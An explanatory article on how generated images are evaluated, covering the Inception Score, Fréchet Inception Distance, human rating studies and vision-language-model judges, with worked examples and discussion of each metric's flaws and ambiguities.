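# Evaluating generated images with FID, Inception Score and vision-language-model judges

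## What an evaluation of generated images has to measure

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures, now mostly from a written prompt. Developers compare generators using automatic scores in place of human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Two of the best-known scores, the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), each reduce thousands of images to a single number. Since about 2023, researchers have also used vision-language models, which can answer questions about a single image. These methods can rank the same generators differently, partly because "better" covers several properties, and a generator can be better in one but worse in another.

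A generator's likelihood, the probability it assigns to real images that were not in its training data, does not reliably measure the quality of the images it generates. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) explains that a model can assign real images a high likelihood and still generate poor ones, or generate good images while assigning real ones a low likelihood.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

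Diffusion models have been the popular design since about 2020. In training, the developer adds a random amount of noise to a real image and trains the network to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise, as *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes. The network estimates the noise, the sampler removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats (250 times for most of the paper's ImageNet models) until a clean image remains. Different starting noise leads to a different image, so one prompt has as many possible images as there are random seeds.

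The network usually also receives a description of what to draw. In class-conditional generation, the description is a label from a fixed list, most often the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A text-to-image model accepts free text, which a language network first turns into numbers. This matters for evaluation because every ImageNet label has real photographs for comparison, whereas most prompts have no matching photograph. A prompt can also specify many details that the model may draw incorrectly.

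### Twenty pictures of an apple

Suppose a generator receives the prompt "an apple" twenty times and returns twenty images.

*Fidelity* is how realistic and free of defects the individual images are. An apple with two stems, or with a shadow on the wrong side, lowers it. *Prompt alignment* is how fully an image matches its prompt. If the prompt describes an apple, a flawless photograph of a pear has high fidelity but poor alignment. *Diversity* is how much the twenty images differ from one another. *Coverage* is how much of the variety in a reference set of real images, chosen for comparison, is reproduced in the twenty images. If the reference set holds red, green and yellow apples, whole and sliced, on trees and in crates, twenty red apples on a white table cover very little of it.

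Diversity and coverage are easy to confuse, but generated images can be diverse without covering the real data. Images of twenty apples made of glass, wool and neon tubing are very diverse but cover almost nothing in a set of orchard photographs. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Borji, for example, defines diversity as how well the samples capture the variation in real data, which is coverage in the sense above.

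An evaluator can check fidelity and alignment on a single image, but needs a set of images to measure diversity and coverage. If a model generates twenty images of an apple, a judge, human or machine, who sees each one without seeing the others cannot tell that they all show nearly the same apple.

"An apple" is also an unusually easy prompt to satisfy. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests generators on posters, slides and similar pictures in which the required lettering can run to more than 1,000 characters. It has 1,600 samples and 39,387 separate checks on whether the pictures convey the right facts and relationships. An image can be partly aligned with such detailed prompts in many ways.

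### Guidance

Without guidance, diffusion models tend to produce varied but often unconvincing samples. Guidance, the usual remedy, is a sampling setting that strengthens the influence of the class or prompt on the output.

Dhariwal and Nichol did this with a classifier. At each denoising step the sampler nudges the image in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the wanted label. With a nudge of normal size, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the right class, yet they did not look like it. Larger nudges took the probability to nearly 100% and fixed the appearance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, then dropped the classifier. They trained one network to predict noise both with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference between its two predictions:

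guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with label − w × prediction without label

Here w is the guidance strength. This version became standard, and *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) describes it as widely adopted for images and video.

Guidance reduces diversity because it favours images that clearly belong to the requested class. In the idealised case, guidance of strength w multiplies the chance of each image by p^w, where p is the probability that the image belongs to that class. If the unguided model produces a shiny red apple (p = 0.9) and a half-eaten one in deep shade (p = 0.5) equally often, the shiny apple appears 1.8 times as often as the other at w = 1 and about 10.5 times as often at w = 4. Malformed images become rarer, which raises fidelity, but so do good images that are unusual. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clouds of points,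 one per class, which move apart and shrink as guidance grows.

A diffusion model's fidelity and diversity therefore depend on the guidance strength, so comparing two generators always partly means comparing the guidance strengths chosen for them.

### Features and the networks that supply them

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. Comparing such lists directly is of little use, because moving an apple ten pixels to the left changes a large share of the numbers, while a person would call it the same picture. Evaluators instead pass each image through a trained network and keep the output of one of its later layers, which is called the image's features, or feature vector. Images with similar content should get similar features, at least for the kinds of content that the network learned to distinguish.

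FID and Inception Score both use Inception-v3, an image classifier trained to assign a photograph to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Inception Score uses the network's final output, a list of 1,000 probabilities, while FID uses the 2,048 numbers from the layer before it. Inception-v3 was not trained to detect a second stem on an apple or to prefer a pleasing composition, and it never receives the prompt. Its classes also cover apples only partly, since Granny Smith is the only variety included.

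A vision-language model (VLM) takes text and one or more images as input and outputs text. To use one as a judge, a researcher gives it the generated image, the prompt and instructions, and it outputs a score (pointwise scoring). The researcher can also give it two images, and it outputs which is better (pairwise comparison). Because the input includes the prompt, a VLM judge can directly assess how well an image matches the prompt (alignment).

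### Asking people

All these methods answer in the end to human judgement, which researchers collect in a few standard ways.

One way to evaluate generated images is to ask people whether they are real. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) showed each participant 50 photographs and 50 generated images and recorded the share of wrong answers. An error rate of 50% means that people are guessing. The best generator of high-resolution faces at the time reached 27.6%. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) applied the same idea to 41 models and found that people mistook *real* photographs for fakes more often when the generator was better, even though the photographs always came from the same pool.

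More recent results vary. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) correctly identified about 76% of generated images and 74% of photographs. Pavão (2025) reports 54% accuracy in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, while people in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reached about 85%. The choice of images probably explains much of this spread. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, and accuracy on individual generated images in the photorealism study ranged from 32% to 99%. Such an error rate measures fidelity, and only for the images tested.

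Another method is to show annotators two images for the same prompt and ask which is better. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gave each pair to between 9 and 19 annotators, who made a single choice based on looks, match to the prompt and overall coherence. Such data can train a preference model, a smaller network that predicts which image people will prefer. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) point out that a win is only relative, since an image can win because the other image was bad, and that comparison images go out of date quickly. They preferred a rating scale, with separate five-point questions for fidelity and alignment, but accepted that ratings are harder to give and tend to be noisier.

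It is not clear that annotators agree more when they compare two images than when they judge one at a time. *TIT-Score* (2025), in which 15 annotators chose left, right or tie, defends comparison as the more consistent method. But Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four formats in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* and found otherwise. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For side-by-side choices, alpha fell below 0.5 in 6 of 12 model comparisons. When annotators answered questions about individual words of the prompt or specific questions about the image, it was between 0.57 and 0.82, so narrow questions seem to help more than comparison does.

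Agreement between people also depends on the wording of the scale, the choice of workers and the prompts. In a pilot by Otani and colleagues, vague scale labels gave an agreement score (alpha) of 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for alignment, and more concrete wording raised these to 0.39 and 0.26. A loosely screened group of workers spent a median of 12 seconds per task and barely agreed (0.11 and 0.10), while a group with Amazon's "Masters" qualification took 25 seconds and reached 0.53 and 0.44. Wiles and colleagues found problems with prompts that need specialist knowledge ("Irn-Bru", a Scottish soft drink) or are a matter of taste ("a futuristic sculpture").

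*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that annotators also agree less when the two generators are close in quality, which is when a developer most needs an answer. Ma and colleagues put average agreement at 59.9% in that paper's dataset and 76.5% in their own. They screened annotators strictly, but their images also span a wider range of quality, so some of the increase may come from easier pairs.

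None of these formats measures diversity well. Borji notes that inspecting images by eye is a limited way to assess it, and that a person can review only so many images in a reasonable time. This is the main argument for computing statistics over large sets of images.

### Correlation and kappa

Suppose people rate five apple images from 1 to 5, and a VLM judge scores the same images from 1 to 10.

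| Image | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. The calculation starts with the difference between each score and its row's average, which is 3 for people and 4 for the judge. Multiplying the two differences for each image and adding up the products gives 19. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two rows' summed squared differences, √(10 × 50), gives a correlation of 0.85. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. The judge's ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, and the correlation is 0.90. It is higher because the outlying 10 counts only as the highest rank, so the only remaining disagreement is the swapped order of B and C. Both measures run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship.

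*GUI-GenBench* (2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.97 between VLM scores and human ratings, but cautions that a high correlation does not establish that the two give the same scores. For example, adding 3 to every VLM score would not change the correlation.

Cohen's kappa is for verdicts in categories, and it corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

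Suppose a person and a judge each mark 20 of 100 images of apples as defective. They agree on 10 defective images and 70 sound ones, or 80% of the total. Two raters who each marked a fifth of the images at random would be expected to agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Kappa was also lower than raw agreement in *MDMR-Bench* (2026), where a Gemini 3 Pro judge agreed with people on 85.3% of checklist decisions, with a kappa of 0.642.

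Such figures need to be compared with the agreement between human annotators. Annotators in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) agreed on 54% of image pairs (κ = 0.30), while those in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) reached 0.690 on a variant of kappa for several raters. A judge with a kappa of 0.3 would roughly match human agreement in the first study but fall well below it in the second.

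### One image or a ranking of generators

Researchers can calculate a metric's correlation with human judgement in two different ways, at the sample level or at the system level. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of text generation, gives the formulas. For the sample-level figure, researchers correlate the metric's scores with the human scores across generators separately for each prompt, then average the correlations. For the system-level figure, they first average each generator's metric scores and human scores over all prompts, then correlate those averages.

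An automatic score can agree with people much more closely on the ranking of generators than on individual images. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for how well a generator redraws a room after a described camera movement. Three annotators ranked six generators on 340 test steps. The score's overall ranking of the six had a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the annotators' ranking, with only the last two places swapped. On individual steps, the average correlation was 0.348. When people preferred one of two outputs, the score was higher for that output about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over hundreds of images cancels errors that fall in both directions, so a score that judges single images poorly can still rank generators well, but averaging does not cancel a bias that consistently favours one generator.

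System-level correlations usually rest on very few generators. FID can only be checked at this level because it has no value for a single image. Otani and colleagues compared four generators, which people ranked for fidelity in the order Stable Diffusion, GLIDE, CogView2, LAFITE. Ranking them by FID gave CogView2, Stable Diffusion, LAFITE, GLIDE. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is 0, but with only four generators, swapping two neighbours in one order changes the correlation by at least 0.2. One such result is therefore weak evidence about FID in general.

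## Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) introduced the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* as a cheap substitute for human annotators. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier design than diffusion models, one network makes images, a second classifies images as real or generated, and the two train against each other. This training doesn't measure how good the images are, so the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort real images from generated ones. The results varied with the task's set-up and the workers' motivation. They also changed drastically when workers received feedback on their mistakes, which made them better at spotting flaws.

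The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3 assigns most of its probability to a single class for each image and the predicted classes vary across the set. The first condition is meant to indicate that each image shows a recognisable object, and the second that the set shows many different things.

### The formula

For an image x, Inception-v3 outputs a probability for every class y, written p(y|x). Averaging these lists over all the generated images gives p(y), the mix of classes in the whole set. The score compares the two:

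IS = exp( E_x KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p(y|x) ln( p(y|x) / p(y) ) over all classes, and is zero when the two lists are identical. E_x is the average over all images. Salimans and colleagues added the final exponential only to make the values easier to compare.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when K classes share it equally. The logarithm of the ratio in the KL formula splits into ln p(y|x) minus ln p(y). The first part contributes minus the entropy of each image's own prediction. The second part contributes −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y), and because p(y|x) averages to p(y) over the set, this averages to the entropy of p(y). The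 result is:

IS = exp( H of p(y) − average H of p(y|x) )

The first term is high when the set contains many classes, and the second is low when the individual predictions are confident.

With K classes, the score lies between 1 and K, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. It cannot exceed K because the first term is at most ln K and the second is at least 0. It cannot fall below 1 because the difference between the terms is never negative. An average of several lists is at least as spread out as the lists themselves are on average. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) proves both bounds. Within this range, the score behaves like a count of classes. For example, if the images fall equally into 100 classes and the classifier is certain about each image, the score is 100.

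Suppose a classifier has only two classes, apple and pear, and outputs their probabilities in that order.

| Predictions | Entropy of p(y) | Average entropy per image | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 1.44 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 2 |
| All (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 90% (1, 0), 10% (0, 1) | 0.325 | 0 | 1.38 |

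In the first row, the two kinds of prediction average to (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. Each single prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the score is exp(0.693 − 0.325), or about 1.44. If the classifier is perfectly confident, the score rises to its maximum of 2. A set of flawless apples and a set of smears that could be either fruit both score 1. The last row has perfectly clear images but nine apples for every pear, and it scores almost the same as the first row, which has an even mix but a less confident classifier. A middling score therefore does not show whether a generator's images lack clarity or variety.

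### The original comparison with people

Salimans and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Workers saw an equal mix of real images and images from the best GAN, and correctly identified 78.7% of them as real or generated. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so images with high scores were somewhat harder to tell from real ones.

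This is fairly thin support. The test covers only the realism of selected images, so it doesn't show whether the score measures diversity. The workers may also have been careless or unfamiliar with such small pictures, since the researchers themselves sorted more than 95% correctly. For comparisons between models, the paper relies largely on the researchers' own impression that the score matched image quality. In those comparisons, real images did score highest, and models that produced nearly the same image over and over scored low.

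"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" advises using a large sample, such as 50,000 images, because part of the score measures diversity. It calls the score a "rough guide" for evaluating models trained on some other criterion and warns against optimising it directly.

### What the formula leaves out

The Inception Score formula does not use real images. A generator that keeps repeating one perfect image for each of the 1,000 classes gets the maximum score of 1,000. The score measures variety between classes, but not variety within them or coverage of the real data. Borji makes the same point about a model that memorises one training example per class. For this reason, Barratt and Sharma ask researchers to report a separate check for memorised images alongside the score.

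The Mode Score (2016) was an early attempt to bring real data into the Inception Score by adding the training set's class distribution to the formula. It takes the average KL divergence between each image's class prediction and the training distribution, then subtracts the divergence between p(y) and the training distribution. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) shows that this is equivalent to the Inception Score, because both divergences contain the same term for the training distribution and the subtraction cancels it. FID, which largely replaced the Inception Score, compares features of generated images with those of real ones and can detect a loss of variety within a class.

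The Inception Score formula doesn't use real data, so real data won't necessarily score highest. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with points on a line instead of images. The points come from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, centred on −1 and 1. Near the middle, even an ideal classifier gives the two classes similar probabilities. The generator with the best possible score puts half its points infinitely far to the left and half infinitely far to the right, where the class is certain. A generator that spreads its points evenly between −100 and 100 also scores higher than the true distribution. Real photographs can be ambiguous too, and a generator can raise its score by not producing ambiguous images.

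The classifier is also limited to its 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it mislabels other content. Barratt and Sharma listed the ten classes that Inception-v3 predicted most for CIFAR-10, whose real classes include cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The list included reasonable predictions, such as "airliner" and "container ship", but also "milk can", "threshing machine" and "fox squirrel". ImageNet divides cats by breed, so the classifier spreads its probability over several classes and appears uncertain even when the picture of a cat is clear.

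Barratt and Sharma measured the classifier's uncertainty as the average entropy of its predictions, in bits, where the maximum is about 10. It was 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation photographs (held out of training), 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for random coloured pixels. By this measure, real CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma conclude that researchers should use the score only for generators trained on ImageNet, or else replace the classifier with one trained on the generator's own dataset. The score was originally used on CIFAR-10, which their advice would rule out unless the classifier were replaced.

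### Scores near the maximum for meaningless images

Barratt and Sharma also directly optimised images for the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues had warned about. They started from random pixels and altered them in small steps to raise the classifier's probability for a chosen class. They repeated this for all 1,000 classes, so the predictions were confident and evenly spread across them. The resulting set scored 986.10, while the best published scores at the time were around 10. When they started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the altered images scored 900.15 but looked no more natural than before.

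Few researchers would do this on purpose. But Barratt and Sharma argue that choosing settings, designs or stopping points by Inception Score applies the same pressure indirectly. They expect a significant effect only if the field continues to do so for a long time.

### Networks, groups and code

The same images can get different Inception Scores from different versions of the classifier. Barratt and Sharma scored 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with two versions of Inception-v3 that had nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet (77.2% and 77.7%). The scores were 9.74 and 10.85, a difference of 11.5%. For ImageNet validation photographs, the difference was 3.5%. They note that differences of this size could account for some published advances. The most common code for the score also used a version of the network with 1,008 outputs instead of 1,000.

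The usual procedure adds another arbitrary choice, the number of groups. It divides 50,000 images into ten groups of 5,000, scores each group separately and averages the results. With 1,000 classes, a group has only about five images per class, too few to estimate p(y) well. Smaller groups also tend to lower the score, because p(y) then resembles the predictions it is compared with. With one image per group, the two are identical and the score is always 1. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the score fell only from 9.91 with one group to 9.81 with twenty. Barratt and Sharma propose calculating p(y) once over the whole set and dropping the exponential, so that the grouping no longer matters.

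Their own results for ImageNet validation photographs, between 63 and 66 with ten groups, are far below more recent figures. An average entropy of 1.97 bits would allow a score of up to 1,000 / 2^1.97, or about 255. One possible cause of the low results is the order of the images. If the code read them class by class, each group of 5,000 would contain only about 100 classes, which would limit its score.

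### What the score looks like in 2026

Current ImageNet generators all score higher than real validation photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) scored 50,000 of these photographs and a range of generators with the same code. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) scored ImageNet training photographs.

| Images | IS | 1,000 / IS |
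|---|---|---|
| Multi-step generator forced to work in one step (Yang and colleagues) | 2.0 | 500 |
| Real validation photographs (Yang and colleagues) | 232.2 | 4.3 |
| Generators in the main comparison (Yang and colleagues) | 256.7–318.8 | 3.9–3.1 |
| Real training photographs (Vashist and colleagues) | 331.7 | 3.0 |
| One generator after further training (Yang and colleagues) | 399.4 | 2.5 |

The last column converts the score into uncertainty per image. If the set covers all 1,000 classes evenly, a score of 232.2 means that a typical prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among 4.3 classes. If coverage is less even, the true number is below 4.3.

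The score still separates working generators from broken ones. The generator that scored 2.0 scored 288.5 when it used its normal 50 steps to make an image. Among working generators, a higher score is much harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between real and generated images, people preferred the real photographs to the output of the strongest generator in the study. A score above 232.2 therefore doesn't show that a generator's images are better than real photographs.

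Guidance probably explains part of the excess, since it tends to produce clear-cut images, whose class predictions have low entropy. It also produces fewer unusual images, but the Inception Score does not penalise this as long as every class remains present.

The generator that scored 399.4 shows how far the Inception Score can diverge from other measures. When Yang and colleagues trained it further to match real images in the features of another network, SigLIP2, its Inception Score improved from 254.6 to 399.4, but its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71.

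### Why training photographs score higher than validation photographs

Both sets of real photographs come from ImageNet, but one scores about 43% higher than the other. A natural explanation is that the classifier was trained on the higher-scoring set. Networks are usually more confident about images they were trained on, which would lower the entropy of each prediction and raise the score. In the figures above, the typical uncertainty falls from 4.3 classes to 3.0.

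Neither paper tests this explanation, and the two figures come from separate research groups that may have used different network weights, image resizing or grouping. Different weights changed scores by 3.5% to 11.5% in Barratt and Sharma's tests, so they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sample size is also an unlikely cause, since Vashist and colleagues found nearly the same score with 10,000 training photographs (330.9) as with 50,000 (331.7). Scoring both sets with the same code would show whether the gap is real. Repeating the test with a classifier trained on only half of the training photographs would show whether familiarity causes it.

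If familiarity is the cause, it affects generators' scores too. Generators usually train on the same ImageNet photographs as the classifier, so one that closely imitates those photographs could score above the validation set without making clearer or more varied images.

### Use in fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

The Inception Score remains in use for text-to-image models, mainly as a check on diversity. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a trained generator so that its images earn a higher reward, for example for matching the prompt, and the generator may settle on a narrow style that reliably earns that reward. In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts such as "a bear washing dishes". After fine-tuning with DDPO, an existing method, the model produced only cartoons for such prompts. Their own method kept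 more of the original styles.

They measured this with a modified Inception Score. Stable Diffusion's training data is much broader than ImageNet, so they replaced Inception-v3 with the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP's encoder outputs features and has no list of classes. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) follows the same approach and describes the calculation. The softmax function turns the features into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these replace p(y|x). The rest of the formula stays the same.

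The resulting values are on a different scale, so they cannot be compared with 232.2 or any other score based on Inception-v3. For the animal prompts, Hu and colleagues report 1.318 for the original model, 1.289 after DDPO and 1.313 after their own method. The order agrees with what they saw in the images, but an obvious change of style moved the score by only 0.03.

The substitution also changes what the score means. An Inception-v3 prediction with low entropy suggests a recognisable object. With CLIP, low entropy means only that a few features are much larger than the rest, and there is no obvious reason why that should indicate a good image. The score still measures how much the features vary across the set, but it mixes differences between prompts with differences between images from the same prompt. Neupane and colleagues generate 1,080 images from 45 prompts, 24 per prompt, and calculate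 one score for all of them. Whales on bicycles differ from cats playing chess, so the set would show some variety even if all 24 images for each prompt were identical.

Neupane and colleagues therefore add a second measure for some of their tests, the average visual difference (LPIPS) between images made from the same prompt. The two measures rank the five methods in that comparison differently, with a Spearman correlation of 0.1. A method called AIG came first by Inception Score (1.315) but fourth by LPIPS, while their own method, iADD, combined with another technique, came third by Inception Score (1.294) and first by LPIPS. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but the Inception Score was a poor guide to variety within prompts in this comparison.

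In another experiment, Neupane and colleagues rewarded images of railway tracks, tunnels and similar scenes when their straight lines met at consistent vanishing points. Higher rewards usually come with a lower Inception Score, as in their other image tests, but here the average reward rose from 0.611 to 0.776 and the Inception Score from 1.274 to 1.288. They suggest that the reward, which depends on detecting lines, favours sharp and structured images, and that this sharpness may itself raise the score. They do not take the increase as proof of better or more varied images. They doubted that the score was reliable for images with such strict geometry, so they asked people to compare the results, and people preferred the images from their method.

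## Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, so a lower score is better. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), which was mainly about a method for training GANs. They objected that the Inception Score does not use real images, and used FID to compare their own training runs.

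### The distortion tests

To support FID, Heusel and colleagues altered a set of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in six ways and at increasing strengths. In five of the tests, they blended in random noise, blurred the faces, covered parts of them with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, or turned 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white. In the sixth, they replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose at every step in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved in the wrong direction.

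The comparison put the Inception Score at a disadvantage. ImageNet has no class for faces, so Barratt and Sharma's later advice would rule out using the score on CelebA. In the sixth test, the score's formula almost guarantees the wrong result, because ImageNet photographs get more confident and more varied predictions than faces do.

The reference set in these tests was the undamaged faces, so FID should rise with any change that moves the features steadily away from theirs, whether or not it damages the images. For example, replacing a face with a sharp photograph of a ship raises FID. The tests therefore don't show that FID measures visible damage specifically. Nobody rated the distorted images either, so the tests don't show that a blurred set and a swirled set with the same FID look equally bad to people.

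### From images to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception-v3 expects. The method matters, because careless resizing and compression alter the features, as *TRIG* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.
2. Run each image through the network and keep the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer. Each number is the average strength of one learned pattern across the image.
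3. For the real and the generated set separately, calculate the mean of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. The means form a list of 2,048 numbers, μ. The covariances form a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, Σ, which has each feature's variance on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how strongly two features rise and fall together.
4. Put the two means and the two covariance tables into the formula:

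FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) )

The letters r and g stand for real and generated. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means across all 2,048 features. It is large when the generated images have, on average, too much or too little of some pattern.

The second term compares the variation around those means. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal, so Tr(Σ_r) and Tr(Σ_g) are the total variances of the real and generated features. The last part subtracts the variation that the two sets share. It uses a matrix square root, which is the table that gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance tables are identical, this square root equals Σ_r and the second term is zero.

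The second term can be large even if every feature has the right variance. Suppose one feature responds to red skin and another to leaves. Each has the same mean and a variance of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 in the real photographs and −0.8 in the generated images, where red apples tend to lack leaves. Each set has a total variance of 2, and the trace of the square root is 1.2. Since the means match, the FID is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.2 = 1.6.

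### The formula with a single feature

With only one feature, the covariance table shrinks to one number, the variance σ², where σ is the standard deviation or spread. The second term becomes σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_rσ_g, which is a perfect square, so:

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces this expression to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet. It is the smallest average squared difference that can be achieved by pairing each value from one distribution with a value from the other. For single numbers, the best pairing matches values by rank, from lowest to highest. For two Gaussians (bell curves), this pairs μ_r + σ_r z with μ_g + σ_g z, where z is the same draw from a standard Gaussian. The difference is (μ_r − μ_g) + (σ_r − σ_g)z. Because z has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, the average squared difference is the formula above. FID is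 thus a squared distance, so doubling the error in the mean quadruples that error's contribution to the score.

The one-feature formula also shows the main ambiguity in the score. In these examples, the reference has mean 0 and spread 1.

| Generator | Mean | Spread | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off target | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Collapsed to a single output | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Too varied | 0 | 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
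| Only two outputs, −1 and +1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If the feature measured how red an apple is, the first generator's apples would vary in colour as much as real ones but be too red on average. The second would draw every apple with the same average redness. The third would draw too many very pale and very dark apples. All three score 1, although each has a different fault for a developer to fix.

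Dhariwal and Nichol chose FID as their main measure because it captures both fidelity and diversity. Since FID combines the two into one number, the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The Gaussian assumption

The last generator in the table has a perfect FID of zero because the formula uses only the mean and covariance, which match those of the reference data. But it produces only two values, neither of which is typical of a bell curve centred on 0.

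The pairing method gives a different result for this generator. The best pairing matches every negative draw from the Gaussian with −1 and every positive draw with +1, leaving an average squared difference of about 0.40. Wu explains that, for distributions of any shape, the formula gives a lower bound on the true squared distance. The formula is exact for two Gaussians and some related families. An FID of zero therefore means that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance, but their distributions may still differ.

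Heusel and colleagues limited FID to means and covariances because a full comparison would be impractical, requiring many more statistics, such as how skewed each feature is. They assumed the features were Gaussian because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so adds the least further structure.

Inception features are not Gaussian. The network sets negative values to zero before averaging them, so no feature can be negative, and many values are close to zero. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) shows this peak near zero in histograms of features from ImageNet validation photographs. *TREND* (2021) measured the features' kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Even with zeros excluded, the kurtosis averaged 28.6, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

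The formula can still be applied to such features, since any set of numbers has a mean and a covariance, but the score does not reflect differences that leave both unchanged. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) counts the normality assumption among FID's main drawbacks and illustrates it with points on a plane. The reference is a single round cloud, and the comparison set is four clouds placed above, below, left and right of its centre (*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, 2024). In a similar test, *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) moves four clouds steadily apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. Both the Fréchet distance and a version corrected for sampling bias stay at zero throughout.

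### The two standard set-ups

Class-conditional generators are usually evaluated against ImageNet. Researchers calculate the mean and covariance of the training photographs' features once and reuse them for every generator. They then calculate the same statistics from 50,000 generated images, the number Heusel and colleagues used. They need this many because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Yang and colleagues note that a reliable estimate takes far more than 2,048 images.

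Dhariwal and Nichol used the whole ImageNet training set as the reference and, where they could, recalculated other models' scores with the same code. Some earlier papers had used arbitrary subsets of the training images, and small differences in software can also change the score.

The usual reference for text-to-image models is MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's DALL-E, evaluated models on 30,000 captions from the MS-COCO validation set. "Zero-shot" means that the model did not train on COCO's captions, but DALL-E's training data did include about 21% of the validation photographs. Removing these photographs from the reference did not significantly change FID.

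The procedure has changed little since. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) picks 30,000 photographs at random from the 2014 validation set and one caption for each. It generates one 256×256-pixel image per caption and compares the results with the same 30,000 photographs, resized and cropped to match.

Its larger model scored 18.74, and the paper argues that the reference set, COCO, puts this model at a disadvantage. COCO captions average 17 tokens (words or parts of words), but three quarters of the model's training pairs came from a collection whose captions average 100. A model trained on short captions and COCO-like photographs would probably do better on the test. The paper does not test this explanation of its own result, but FID's formula does reward resemblance to COCO, whatever a developer wants the model to draw.

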